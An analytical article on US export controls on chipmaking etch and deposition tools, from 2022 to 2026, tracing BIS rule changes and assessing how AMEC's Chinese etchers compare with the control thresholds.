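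A hardware limit is likely to be the easiest kind for a Chinese toolmaker to pass. If AMEC can buy or make a pulsed power supply and fast valves, it can fit them long before it can match an American etcher's yield in a factory. Selectivity and fluorine content are better evidence of skill, if someone other than the maker has measured them.

### How the comments changed the text

Many of the drafting problems in 3B090 came from haste. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in October 2022 that the need was too urgent to take public comments first. The tool limits took effect on the day BIS released them, and companies had until 12 December to comment. BIS received 43 relevant comments, which it summarised and answered in the October 2023 rule.

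The clearest mistake involved tungsten. Paragraph a.2 of 3B090 covered chemical vapour deposition tools "capable of" filling a structure with cobalt or tungsten from the bottom up, leaving no void or seam larger than 3 nm. A commenter pointed out that chipmakers had used chemical vapour deposition of tungsten for more than two decades, at the 90 nm node and larger, and suggested that BIS had included the words "or tungsten" by accident.

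This overstated the problem a little, since the paragraph required a bottom-up process and a nearly perfect fill, which not every old tungsten tool could achieve. But to ship one without a licence, an exporter had to be confident that no recipe would ever make it meet both requirements. BIS accepted that "capable of" could catch equipment for older logic chips. In the new d.2, it limited the tungsten control to selective bottom-up growth and dropped the 3 nm figure.

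Another commenter objected to paragraph a.6, which covered physical vapour deposition tools "capable of" putting a cobalt layer 10 nm thick or less on top of a copper or cobalt wire. Factories had used such equipment for more than ten years to make older chips, including those at the 65 nm node. The thickness limit was a poor test of how advanced a tool was, because an ordinary sputtering machine loaded with cobalt can make a thinner layer if the operator stops it sooner. BIS agreed that the paragraph was not tailored to advanced chips and dropped it.

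BIS was less accommodating about atomic layer deposition. The 2022 text covered tools capable of filling a structure with tungsten or cobalt, without voids, if the opening was less than 40 nm wide and the aspect ratio was above 5:1. A commenter said that this also covered tools that had been used to make older chips for more than a decade. BIS replied that it had not adopted the commenter's recommendation, and gave the wrong number for the new paragraph, which is d.7. But it had rewritten the text to remove cobalt, the 5:1 ratio and the void-free requirement. It also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in the regulation, though it used "designed to" in its explanation.

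Some of these changes broadened the control. A tool designed to fill 35 nm channels with tungsten now falls under d.7 even if the channels are shallow and the filling has holes in it.

Not all industry comments favoured looser limits. One commenter told BIS that its paragraph on electroplating cobalt left out electroless plating, which serves the same purpose but deposits the metal by a chemical reaction instead of an outside current. BIS added electroless plating to the paragraph. It also rewrote the gate-metal paragraph, but rejected the wording another commenter had proposed.

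The change from "capable of" to "designed for" suits the way companies sell deposition tools. Applied Materials or Lam may sell a standard platform and let the customer choose the chambers, gases and recipes, so the exporter cannot easily foresee everything the tool might do.

The drawback is that a buyer may develop a controlled process on a tool that its maker designed for something else. BIS kept part of the older approach. A note to d.6 still includes equipment "capable of" one kind of selective deposition, and c.1.b covers etchers "enabling" the fabrication of deep holes.

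A threshold that only requires a tool to be "designed for" a process is easy for Chinese tools to meet. Paragraph d.2 contains no figure for voids, resistance or speed. If Naura designs a machine to fill contacts with cobalt by chemical vapour deposition, the machine meets the threshold whether or not a factory can get a usable yield from it. The same is true of d.1, on cobalt plating. A Chinese product in one of these categories shows that someone in China is trying to supply the process, but judging the product's quality requires separate evidence.

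### Were these tools available only from Wassenaar members?

In explaining the etching limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that "atomically precise equipment described in this rule" was available only from Wassenaar members. It named no suppliers or models and, unlike in 2015, did not report any inspection of Chinese tools.

BIS also did not define "atomically precise". Item c.1.c requires a pulsed power supply, a fast valve and a chuck with enough heating zones, but no particular precision. A Chinese etcher with those parts would fall inside the limit even if its results were mediocre. The statement could therefore have been true of the equipment BIS had in mind but false of some equipment that c.1.c covers.

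Public evidence about Chinese etchers in 2023 was mixed. AMEC had been saying since 2018 that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, had approved one of its etchers for 5 nm production. If so, an AMEC machine was good enough for at least one step in a more advanced process than any Chinese factory was running. This makes it more plausible that a Chinese etcher could come near the c.1.c limit. It does not prove that one passed it, because a 5 nm chip needs many different etches and AMEC's claim does not establish which parts the machine contained.

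The claim also has no bearing on the 100:1 selectivity limit, because TSMC's 5 nm chips use fin transistors, which have no silicon-germanium layers to remove from between sheets. No Chinese factory was mass-producing gate-all-around chips in 2023, so Chinese toolmakers had no domestic customer that could test such an etcher in production. BIS's statement is most plausible for this limit. Whether Chinese tools pass the deep-hole limit depends on three conditions together, so a claim about aspect ratio alone is not enough to establish it.

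In the same rule, BIS said it kept a control on parts for Chinese toolmakers because domestic Chinese equipment would weaken its other controls. This suggests that BIS did not expect the Wassenaar members' lead to last on its own.

A Chinese factory might still have been able to buy the tools even if every supplier was in a Wassenaar country, because membership does not oblige a government to control items outside the common list. BIS acknowledged that these tools were not yet on that list. Japan had added advanced chipmaking equipment to its own controls in July 2023, but toolmakers in allied countries that had not done so could count as foreign sources under the test that BIS applied in 2015. BIS said it was acting in anticipation of agreement among Wassenaar members, but Russia is a member and could block a consensus.

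### If an uncontrolled tool does the same job

The October 2023 rule included another response to foreign competition. Under section 744.23(d) of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval of a licence "when there is a foreign-made item available" that was outside US jurisdiction and performed the same function as the American item. It would also presume approval for buyers based in the United States or certain allied countries, provided no company from an arms-embargoed country held a majority stake. The rule joined the two exceptions with "and", but BIS explained that an applicant needed to meet only one.

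The foreign-item clause mattered most for factories making advanced chips, where BIS otherwise presumed denial. With or without the clause, BIS reviewed applications case by case if a tool needed a licence only because it passed a 3B001 limit and was going to a plant outside the end-use rules.

A Chinese tool could count as "foreign-made" under the clause's wording, because the clause named no country of origin and the term ordinarily means made outside the United States in American export law. Lam could therefore have cited an AMEC tool to argue that BIS should approve a similar American etcher for the same customer, but only if AMEC built the tool with too little American content or technology to bring it under US jurisdiction.

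This test was much easier to meet than the foreign-availability test, because it set no standard of quality or quantity. BIS did not define "same function", and nothing else in the rule settled how broadly to read it. On a broad reading, any directional etcher that cuts insulating material performs the same function as any other, so one mediocre Chinese machine could have helped an American firm sell a far better one. On a narrow reading, the foreign tool would have to do the same process step to a similar standard.

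It probably had little value for the most important sales. SMIC, China's largest foundry, and YMTC, its main NAND maker, were already on the Entity List, each with its own licence policy. When more than one policy applies to an application for a tool of this kind, BIS uses the most restrictive.

The rules on how US persons may support deliveries of foreign-made tools had a parallel clause that was even more lenient. BIS presumed approval when the activity involved a foreign-made item outside US jurisdiction that did the same job as an item under US jurisdiction. Almost any foreign tool that met the 3B001 parameters would qualify, since the parameters describe what comparable American tools do, so the exception, read literally, covered most of what the rule was meant to restrict.

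Both presumptions lasted less than five months. On 4 April 2024, in what it presented as corrections and clarifications, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced them with case-by-case review. For chipmaking tools, the new test was whether equipment outside the licence requirement of section 744.23 performed the same function. BIS reasoned that refusing a licence "may not further national security" when the buyer had such an alternative. Under this wording, a Chinese tool can still help an applicant, but officials no longer presume approval.

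The case-by-case version is probably still in effect, since BIS still applies the same-function test to one group of Chinese companies on the Entity List. The law requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential, so it isn't publicly known whether any American toolmaker has used an AMEC or Naura machine to support an application.

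## December 2024: a stricter and a looser tier of limits

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided its limits on chipmaking tools between two main entries. Tools that it judged specific to advanced chips stayed in 3B001, so an exporter still needed a licence to send one to any buyer in China. Tools that factories also use for older chips went into a new entry, 3B993, where the licence requirement depends on the buyer. These included etchers that cut deep holes for memory chips, which BIS moved from 3B001.

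On the same day, BIS extended its authority to many more foreign-made tools and added 140 organisations, including Naura, to the Entity List. These two steps often matter more than any measurement of the tool when the buyer is a listed factory.

### September 2024: two etching limits go worldwide

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which took effect on 6 September, had already extended two of the four etching limits from 2023 to shipments to any country. Those limits had previously required a licence only for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. One covers non-directional dry etchers with a silicon-germanium selectivity of 100:1 or more (c.1.a). The other covers directional etchers with pulsed power, gas valves faster than 300 milliseconds and at least 20 heating zones (c.1.c). The rule did not extend the limits on wet etchers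 or deep holes.

A worldwide licence requirement makes it harder for a company in a third country to order an etcher and pass it on to China. BIS presumed it would approve sales to a group of partner countries, and a licence exception covered countries that had adopted equivalent controls. BIS described the limits as consistent with those of several international partners. The limits were not on the Wassenaar list, and BIS noted that the law required it to try to have them added.

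Before the rule, BIS reviewed an etcher sale to China case by case if the plant was outside the end-use rules and the etcher needed a licence only because it passed a 3B001 limit. From September 2024, BIS presumed denial for these two kinds of etcher, whatever the plant made.

### Why BIS split the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that tools in 3B993 help make advanced chips but "also have legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production". It concluded that they did not warrant a nationwide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. It reserved 3B001 for tools used only for advanced chips or designed specifically for them.

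Seven kinds of tool moved down to the looser tier, including deep-hole etchers, two kinds of insulator deposition tool, an older class of lithography machine, and some annealing and cleaning equipment.

The argument for moving the deep-hole etchers to the looser tier rests on BIS's own definition of an advanced chip. The 2023 limit covered etchers for 64-layer NAND, so it restricted sales to factories whose chips BIS did not consider advanced. The argument against the move is that a factory can use the same etcher to build a 128-layer chip in two stacks. Without the country-wide control, whether a sale needs a licence depends only on what the seller knows about the factory.

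BIS's decision to move the limit also fits poorly with its statement, in the same document, that etching with these features produces the vertical edges needed for leading-edge devices, including gate-all-around transistors.

To help sellers judge their customers, BIS added eight "red flags", or warning signs that a seller must resolve before shipping. One arises when a factory that supposedly makes older chips orders a tool designed for advanced ones. Another arises when the buyer's building is physically connected to a building that makes advanced chips, because wafers could move between the two. BIS treats such buildings as a single advanced facility unless the exporter can show otherwise. A third arises when a new customer shares managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List.

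These warnings are less useful for 3B993 tools. BIS's example of a mismatched order involves equipment under the country-wide control, which no longer covers deep-hole etchers. An older memory plant also has an ordinary reason to buy such an etcher.

BIS also created a smaller entry, 3B994, on similar grounds. It covers some optical measuring tools and ion implanters, which fire atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The limits on implanters are broad. One covers any volume-production machine for 300 mm wafers with a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes and a beam energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts. Factories making older chips also use implanters in this range, so meeting that limit is weak evidence that a machine is advanced. BIS said it would keep reviewing the entry.

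### The paired limits

For several kinds of tool, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a demanding limit in 3B001 and an easier one in 3B993.

| Tool and property | 3B001: licence for any buyer in China | 3B993: licence depends on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Directional etcher with pulsed power: valve switching time | Under 300 milliseconds | Under 500 milliseconds |
| Directional etcher with pulsed power: heating zones | 20 or more | 10 or more |
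| DRAM insulator deposition: aspect ratio | Above 200:1 | Above 50:1 |
| DRAM insulator deposition: dielectric constant | Above 40 | Above 35 |
| Carbon hard mask deposition: density | Above 1.7 g/cm³ | Above 1.6 g/cm³ |
| Carbon hard mask deposition: thickness | Above 2 µm | No limit |
| Deposition of silicon-carbon insulators using radicals: width of opening | Under 35 nm | Under 70 nm |
| Deep-ultraviolet lithography: alignment error between layers | 1.5 nm or less | Above 1.5 nm, up to 2.4 nm |

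The DRAM limits concern the insulator inside the capacitor that stores each bit. The charge a capacitor holds at a given voltage rises with its area and with the insulator's dielectric constant. To maintain that charge as cells shrink, designers make the capacitor taller or choose an insulator with a higher constant. In an opening 20 nm wide, a depth-to-width ratio of 50:1 means a depth of 1 µm, and 200:1 means 4 µm.

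BIS associated 50:1 with advanced DRAM and 200:1 with "3D DRAM", which stacks memory cells inside a single chip. No company was mass-producing 3D DRAM in 2024. The country-wide limit therefore targeted a future product, while tools for the DRAM then in production fell under 3B993 at most.

The wording of both DRAM paragraphs may also exclude tools that BIS meant to cover. BIS explained that the insulators in question need two metal precursors (the compounds that supply the metal), but the regulation covers equipment that injects "more than two". Strontium titanate, a candidate insulator with a very high dielectric constant, contains two metals. Under a literal reading, a machine with one precursor for strontium and one for titanium falls outside both paragraphs, however deep the openings it can coat.

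A carbon hard mask protects parts of a wafer during a long etch. If the etch removes the underlying layers three times as fast as the mask, etching a hole 6 µm deep uses up 2 µm of carbon. The 2 µm condition in 3B001 therefore suits tall memory stacks. It replaced the 2023 limit, which covered masks more than 100 nm thick with a stress below 450 megapascals.

The mask limit in 3B993 has no thickness condition and covers all chemical vapour deposition, with or without a plasma. A tool designed for masks 1 µm thick with a density of 1.8 g/cm³ passes the 3B993 limit but not the 3B001 limit. BIS set this broader limit because of repeated patterning, in which a denser mask transfers fine lines more accurately. The density figures in the two limits are only about 6% apart, and neither paragraph specifies how to measure density, so laboratories using different methods could disagree about a film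 near the boundary.

BIS also added limits to 3B001 that have no looser counterpart. One covers tools for atomic layer deposition of molybdenum or ruthenium, metals that can replace tungsten in very narrow wiring. It applies only if the metal source runs above 75 °C and the chamber uses a hydrogen-containing gas at a pressure of at least 4 kilopascals. Another covers cleaning tools that dry wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide, which has no surface tension to pull delicate structures together.

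New limits in 3B993 cover tools that heat a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than two milliseconds and tools that inspect patterned wafers for defects of 21 nm or smaller. Inspection tools are covered only if they also have one of several listed light or electron sources.

Some changes corrected flaws in earlier controls. BIS deleted paragraph d.11 of 3B001 because its parameters did not cover the tools it was meant to control, though other paragraphs covered them. It also changed d.4, on metal contacts and wiring, which had applied only to machines that keep the wafer in a high vacuum or an inert gas between steps. BIS removed that condition, so a maker can no longer avoid d.4 by changing the conditions in which its machine moves a wafer.

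### Etching the connections in stacked memory

The same rule required a licence to send China high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors need. BIS also added two limits to 3B001 on etchers used to make HBM.

To make the through-silicon vias that connect HBM chips, a factory etches holes partway into the wafer from the front and fills them with copper. It then grinds down the back of the wafer, stopping just short of the copper. A final "reveal" etch removes the last few micrometres of silicon, so the copper tips stick out and can connect to the next chip.

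Paragraph c.4 covers tools that etch the holes. Its three conditions are an aspect ratio of at least 10:1, an etch rate above 7 µm per minute and a variation in depth of 2% or less. The explanation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the last figure as "less than 2%", but the regulation also covers exactly 2%. BIS believed that a ratio of 10:1 separated the holes in advanced packaging from those in older processes. It added the conditions on speed and evenness because high-volume production requires both.

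At 7 µm per minute, a chamber etching holes 50 µm deep processes roughly eight wafers an hour, not counting handling time. A chamber that runs at half that speed falls outside the limit, and a factory could match the output by buying twice as many chambers. It would need more money and floor space, but it could still make HBM.

For a hole 50 µm deep, 2% is 1 µm. Holes of uneven depth leave copper tips of uneven height after the reveal etch, which makes it harder to join the chips. But the regulation does not define how to calculate the 2%. The plasma-etching limit that BIS dropped after 2015 specified three standard deviations and how much of the wafer's edge to exclude. If the depths of 50 µm holes have a standard deviation of 0.5 µm, the variation is 1% at one standard deviation and 3% at three, so the same tool could pass or fail depending on which figure its maker uses.

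Paragraph c.3 covers the reveal etch and contains no numerical performance limit. To be covered, a tool must have at least two independent radio-frequency sources, at least two independent gas sources, a way to detect when the etch has reached the vias, and a way to correct for uneven grinding.

BIS reviews applications for c.4 tools case by case if no other end-use or buyer rule applies. A factory making HBM is unlikely to qualify for this review. Since January 2025, BIS has counted any DRAM chip with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias as advanced, so a plant that makes such chips falls under the end-use rules.

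### One etcher under the 2023 and 2024 texts

A hypothetical etcher for insulating materials cuts holes 80 nm wide to an aspect ratio of 60:1, so the holes are 4.8 µm deep, enough for about 96 layers of NAND at 50 nm per layer. The machine has pulsed power, gas valves that switch in 250 milliseconds and a chuck with 12 heating zones.

Under the 2023 text, this etcher met every condition of 3B001.c.1.b, the limit on deep holes. It did not meet c.1.c because it had fewer than 20 heating zones, but meeting one paragraph was enough for an American exporter to need a licence to send it to any buyer in China.

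In the 2024 text, c.1.b is empty and the etcher still has too few heating zones for c.1.c. The etcher now meets 3B993.c.1, which has the same conditions as the old c.1.b. It also meets 3B993.c.3, which requires pulsed power, a valve faster than 500 milliseconds and at least 10 heating zones. The exporter can ship the etcher without a licence to an unlisted factory if the exporter knows that the factory makes only older chips.

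Under the 2023 text, fitting valves that switch in 400 milliseconds would have moved the machine from 3B001 to 3B991, the entry for ordinary equipment, even if it cut the same holes. Under the 2024 text, the slower valves take it out of 3B993.c.1, but it still meets c.3 and so stays in 3B993. BIS has put both versions of this machine in 3B993, which loosened the control on the one with fast valves and tightened it on the one with slow valves.

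The table shows how two hardware changes affect the result. In every row, the machine cuts the same holes and has pulsed power.

| Valve switching time | Heating zones | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 milliseconds | 12 | 3B001.c.1.b | 3B993.c.1 and c.3 |
| 400 milliseconds | 12 | 3B991 | 3B993.c.3 |
| 400 milliseconds | 8 | 3B991 | 3B991 |
| 250 milliseconds | 20 | 3B001.c.1.b and c.1.c | 3B001.c.1.c |

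Adding eight heating zones to the original machine would bring it back under the country-wide control without making its holes any deeper. The entry an etcher falls under depends on its number of heating zones and the speed of its valves, so a Chinese maker's claim to have reached 60:1 does not establish which entry would cover its machine.

BIS added one limit that applies whatever hardware a tool uses. Paragraph c.2 of 3B993 covers tools for 300 mm wafers that can cut insulating material to an aspect ratio above 30:1 in openings narrower than 40 nm. BIS wrote it for DRAM capacitors. It partly closes the gap that the 2023 text left for etchers that chill the wafer instead of using fast valves. But NAND holes are usually wider than 40 nm, so a chilled-wafer etcher that can cut 60:1 holes only in 80 nm openings, and has no valve faster than 500 milliseconds, still falls outside both entries.

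### Foreign-made tools and the foreign direct product rule

American licence requirements normally apply to goods exported from the United States and to foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. A foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two such rules for chipmaking tools, because Chinese buyers had kept buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology, software or components.

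One rule applies to tools that pass the country-wide limits in 3B001, whoever the Chinese buyer is. The other applies only to factories that BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, but it covers a much wider range of equipment, including ordinary tools in 3B991.

A foreign tool comes under either rule if it has one of several links to American technology. The easiest link to establish is a chip inside the tool that was made with American equipment. BIS concluded that American equipment is so common in chip factories that an exporter should presume any chip was made with it. Modern etching and deposition tools contain chips in their controllers, so almost all of them have this link. BIS also removed the minimum share of American content for covered tools that contain an American-made chip.

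The rules depend heavily on where a tool comes from and who sells it. BIS exempted a number of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The rule on Footnote 5 factories applies to tools outside the country-wide limits.

| Sale to a Footnote 5 factory | Tools that need an American licence |
|---|---|
| From Japan, by a Japanese firm | None under this rule |
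| From South Korea, by a South Korean firm | 3B993, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| From Malaysia, by a Japanese firm | 3B993 |
| From Malaysia, by an American or South Korean firm | 3B991, 3B993 and 3B994 |
| Within China, by a Chinese firm | 3B991, 3B993 and 3B994 |

In the last two rows, the paired limits hardly matter. Etchers with 8 heating zones and etchers with 12 both need a licence, because the rule also covers 3B991. The thresholds matter more in the second and third rows, where the rule covers only tools that pass a 3B993 limit.

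Passing a 3B993 limit seldom creates a new licence requirement for tools shipped from the United States. The Footnote 5 factories generally already need a licence for any American item, and the end-use rules cover unlisted factories that make advanced chips. An unlisted factory known to make only older chips can buy a 3B991 or 3B993 tool without a licence.

BIS created a licence exception for listed factories that do not currently make advanced chips, and made one organisation eligible. Suppliers can use it to sell that organisation ordinary equipment, but nothing in 3B001, 3B993 or 3B994, which shows what BIS was trying to keep out of older production lines. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation and confirm every year that the tools are not making advanced chips. They also cannot use the exception to maintain certain more capable tools the factory already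 owns.

BIS wrote that the Footnote 5 rule would help "to address foreign availability concerns". In 2015 it had responded to foreign availability by dropping a control, but this time it tried to bring the foreign suppliers under American authority. That can work on a South Korean company that needs American customers and components. It has much less effect on a Chinese toolmaker selling to a Chinese factory, because Washington can hardly enforce the requirement there.

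### Which toolmakers and factories BIS listed

The companion Entity List rule named both toolmakers and chip factories. The toolmakers included Naura and many of its subsidiaries, Piotech, ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary, and SiCarrier, a younger firm with links to Huawei. BIS did not add AMEC.

The factories included SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn, both reportedly linked to Huawei. BIS also gave Footnote 5 status to several SMIC companies that were already on the list. It did not add ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, so sales of 3B993 tools to CXMT depended on whether the particular plant made advanced chips.

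The rule treated China's two largest toolmakers differently. An American supplier needs a licence to sell Naura anything under US jurisdiction, even a simple seal or cable. The main restriction on AMEC covers items on the Commerce Control List that will be used to make listed kinds of tools, so AMEC could still buy many unlisted American parts without a licence.

This difference does not show that BIS considered Naura's tools better than AMEC's. BIS lists companies based on its judgement of their activities, and it does not need to test their machines against 3B001 or 3B993 first. The listing does not stop Naura from selling tools in China, but it makes American parts harder to obtain, which could slow production or force Naura to redesign its machines around other suppliers.

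Because BIS restricts companies by name, buyers also have a reason to use unlisted companies. In September 2025, BIS listed two Chinese firms, GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor, for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC companies.

BIS tried to deal with one version of this problem that same month by extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, a Naura or SMIC subsidiary that BIS has not listed by name does not automatically face its parent's restrictions.

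### Changes to the limits since December 2024

The etching and deposition limits in the eCFR on 12 August 2026 were the same as in December 2024, but BIS had made two kinds of changes to the surrounding rules.

In December 2024, entries 3B993 and 3B994 covered only complete machines. By August 2026, their headings also covered "specially designed" components and accessories, as the heading of 3B001 already did. A chuck that a supplier developed specifically for a 3B993 etcher can now fall under 3B993. The change affects repairs to tools that Chinese factories already own, as well as sales of new machines.

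The other is about upgrades to lithography machines. New paragraphs in both entries cover items that improve a deep-ultraviolet immersion machine's resolution and also reduce its alignment error to a listed level. Without these paragraphs, a company could have exported a less capable machine and sent the improvements later. BIS has added no similar paragraph for etchers. A kit that raised a chuck from 12 heating zones to 20 would need a licence for every Chinese buyer only if it counted as a specially designed component of a 3B001 tool.

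The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another chip rule in November 2026, mainly about computing power. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions by using advanced chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. The announcement does not mention chipmaking tools. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and tighter checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for outside designers.

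A temporary general licence lets toolmakers from the United States and certain allied countries send specified controlled items to China so that suppliers there can make parts for them. In the December 2024 rule, BIS extended this licence to several of the new 3B993 categories and set it to expire on 31 December 2026. If it lapses, the toolmakers will have to get another authorisation or move this work out of China.

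## Chinese etching tools measured against the limits

AMEC reports that its deepest-cutting etcher in production reaches an aspect ratio of 60:1, twice the 30:1 specified in the American limits on deep holes. The other etching limits are harder to check. AMEC sells or is developing machines for most of the steps that BIS wants to restrict, but it seldom publishes the valve speed, number of heating zones or selectivity that determines whether a machine passes a limit.

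Most of the evidence comes from AMEC's Chinese-language annual report for 2025 (中微公司, *2025 年年度报告*). AMEC's directors accept legal liability for its accuracy, so it carries more weight than a trade-fair brochure. But the auditors examined only the accounts and not the machines, and a phrase such as "internationally advanced" commits the company to very little. AMEC also buys parts from suppliers around the world, so it may prefer not to publish specifications that correspond line by line to an American export control.

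AMEC (中微公司) develops a tool in four stages: concept, alpha, beta and volume production. It tests an alpha machine in its own laboratory and usually sends a beta machine to a customer for qualification. It counts its output in reaction stations, each of which holds a wafer during processing. AMEC reported more than 8,800 stations in production on over 220 lines in *2026 年半年度业绩预告的自愿性披露公告* (2026), a preliminary notice of its first-half results. That total covers every kind of tool it makes, and the number of machines is much smaller because one machine can have up to six stations.

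### Deep holes in NAND and DRAM

AMEC sells the Primo UD-RIE for etching deep holes. The machine makes a plasma between two parallel plates and drives high-energy ions into hard insulating materials. AMEC says in its annual report that customers began using it in large-scale production for deep holes in 2024 and for deep trenches in 2025. The company also describes its 60:1 etcher for insulating materials as standard equipment in China. It does not name the model, but the UD-RIE is the only machine in production that it describes as built for ultra-high aspect ratios.

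A 60:1 hole 100 nm wide is 6 µm deep, enough for about 120 layers of NAND at 50 nm per layer. AMEC also says factories use its etchers to make NAND with more than 200 layers. Both claims can be true if the factories build each chip as two stacks and etch them separately.

AMEC does not publish the width of the holes, but its etcher should be able to exceed the limit even if they are slightly too wide to be covered. Paragraph c.1 of entry 3B993 covers only openings narrower than 100 nm, and holes in NAND are about that size. However, the limit depends on what the machine can do. If AMEC reached 60:1 in a hole 110 nm wide, that hole was 6.6 µm deep. To exceed 30:1 at a width of 95 nm, the machine would only need to etch slightly deeper than 2.85 µm, less than half that depth.

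The same paragraph also requires pulsed power and a fast gas valve. AMEC has used pulsed power before. Moov's *Primo SSC AD-RIE*, a listing on a marketplace for chipmaking equipment, includes synchronised pulsed power among the features of an etcher that AMEC launched in 2013. It is less clear whether the UD-RIE's valves are fast enough to meet the requirement. AMEC's annual report gives no speed for them, and the tool may not need fast valves, because a factory can etch a deep hole with much the same gas mixture from start to finish.

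Paragraph c.2 of 3B993, the limit for DRAM capacitors, requires only a depth-to-width ratio above 30:1 in openings narrower than 40 nm, with no conditions on hardware. A hole 39 nm wide meets this limit at a depth of about 1.2 µm. The difficulty of getting ions and fresh gas to the bottom of a hole depends more on this ratio than on the width, so a machine that reaches 60:1 in NAND probably reaches 30:1 in a narrower hole. Keeping thousands of such narrow holes round and separate is a different problem. AMEC does not report which etcher, if any, its customers use for DRAM capacitors.

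Whether a tool passes c.2 also depends on the material it etches. In a November 2024 note, the brokerage 中邮证券 (China Post Securities) listed another AMEC machine, the Nanova VE HP, as in volume use for etching deep polysilicon masks in DRAM. A factory can use such a mask to cut the capacitor holes, but polysilicon is not an insulator, so etching the mask is not evidence that the Nanova passes c.2.

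### The 90:1 machine and low-temperature etching

AMEC launched a deeper-cutting etcher, the Primo XD-RIE, in September 2026. According to TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026), which draws on Chinese press reports, AMEC designed it for advanced 3D memory, whose holes have aspect ratios of 70:1 to 90:1. At 90:1, a hole 100 nm wide is 9 µm deep, so a factory could etch about 180 layers in one pass.

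The step from 60:1 to 90:1 is hard because the ions have to travel almost perfectly straight. An ion that enters at the centre of a hole reaches the bottom without touching a wall only if its path is within about 0.95° of vertical at 30:1, 0.48° at 60:1 and 0.32° at 90:1. Electronics For You's *Six Semiconductor Tools Target Advanced Chipmaking* describes a high-power DC bias on the XD-RIE, a steady voltage that makes the ions' energies more uniform and their paths straighter. The machine also has magnetic coils in four zones to even out the plasma, and a chuck that tolerates low temperatures.

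Chilling the wafer makes more of the etching gas stick to the bottom of the hole, which speeds up the reaction there. It also reduces the need for carbon-rich gases, which protect the walls of the hole but can clog its mouth. In the annual report, AMEC said it had finished laboratory development of a new deep-hole etcher for very low temperatures and highly corrosive gases, and that its process used much less fluorocarbon gas than the previous generation. The XD-RIE is probably that machine. Neither TrendForce nor Electronics For You named a customer for it, so the 90:1 figure is for a product that has been announced but, unlike the 60:1 machine, is not known to be in use.

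Like other chilled-wafer etchers, the XD-RIE could still fall outside both control list entries. AMEC has not disclosed the machine's valve speed or the number of heating zones in its chuck. The four magnetic zones do not count towards a limit on heating zones. Electronics For You describes the machine as aimed at DRAM as well as NAND, so it is more likely to be capable of etching the narrower openings in c.2.

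AMEC says one low-temperature etcher, the Nanova LUX-Cryo, has already passed a customer's qualification, won repeat orders and gone into volume production on the customer's next-generation line. The machine uses a different kind of plasma, with gentler ions, for softer or thinner materials. AMEC does not give the temperature or the type of chip. The temperature would not matter for export control, because no American etching limit mentions it.

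### Logic chips: valves and heating zones

Valve speed and the number of heating zones mainly determine whether an etcher for logic chips passes the threshold in 3B001.c.1.c or the looser one in 3B993. Toolmakers usually show the quality of their machines by citing the node at which a factory uses them, but readers can't determine either specification from the node.

AMEC reports that several advanced logic customers are testing its machine for conductor etching, which shapes silicon and metal, at 5 nm to 3 nm, and that some have made it their standard machine for certain steps in volume production. For etching insulating materials, it reports batch sales to foreign factories at 3 nm and beyond. In the summary of the previous year's report, 中微公司's *2024 年年度报告摘要* (2025), it had counted more than 300 stations qualified on foreign lines at 5 nm and below.

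These foreign sales are small. AMEC's revenue outside mainland China was about 326 million yuan in 2025, or 2.6% of the total, including parts and machines for making LEDs. Sales in Taiwan fell 32%, and sales in other countries fell 22%. A foreign factory may use an AMEC etcher for a few steps and buy all its other etchers from Lam Research or Tokyo Electron.

TrendForce also relayed a Chinese report, based on unnamed industry sources, that TSMC's Nanjing plant ordered AMEC etchers described as 5 nm tools. The plant makes much older generations of chip, mainly 16 nm and 28 nm, so even if the report is right, the order would not show that AMEC's machines were making 5 nm chips there.

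By the end of 2025, AMEC had built a prototype of a new etcher for insulating layers in logic chips at 7 nm and below. It has five fast-switching gas lines designed for atomic layer etching of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, and AMEC planned process and endurance tests for early 2026. AMEC does not give the switching time, but slow valves would make atomic layer etching uneconomic. The company also sells atomic layer deposition machines, which need quick gas changes too, so it very likely has access to suitable valves.

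The number of heating zones is harder to guess. Silicon Semiconductor's *AMEC bags repeat orders for etch tool from Korean memory stalwart* describes the older Primo SSC AD-RIE as having temperature control in "multiple" zones, which could be above or below the strict limit of 20. AMEC's newer logic etchers may well have enough zones, since fine patterns require a uniform temperature, but the company's descriptions don't give the number.

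Some of AMEC's most impressive numbers are irrelevant to the limits. The company reports that the etching speeds of the two stations in its Primo Twin-Star can match to within 0.02 nm per minute, a difference of less than a tenth of a silicon atom's width each minute. This helps a factory get the same result from every station, but BIS set no limit on the match between stations, so a machine could reach this figure and still fall outside every etching paragraph.

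### Selective etching of silicon-germanium

Paragraph 3B001.c.1.a covers dry etchers that can free the silicon sheets of a gate-all-around transistor with a selectivity of at least 100:1. AMEC reports good progress on a chemical vapour etcher for its customers' next generation of logic and memory chips. Such machines use reactive gas without bombarding the wafer with ions, so they etch in every direction and are suited to freeing the sheets. AMEC does not say which materials its machine separates or with what selectivity.

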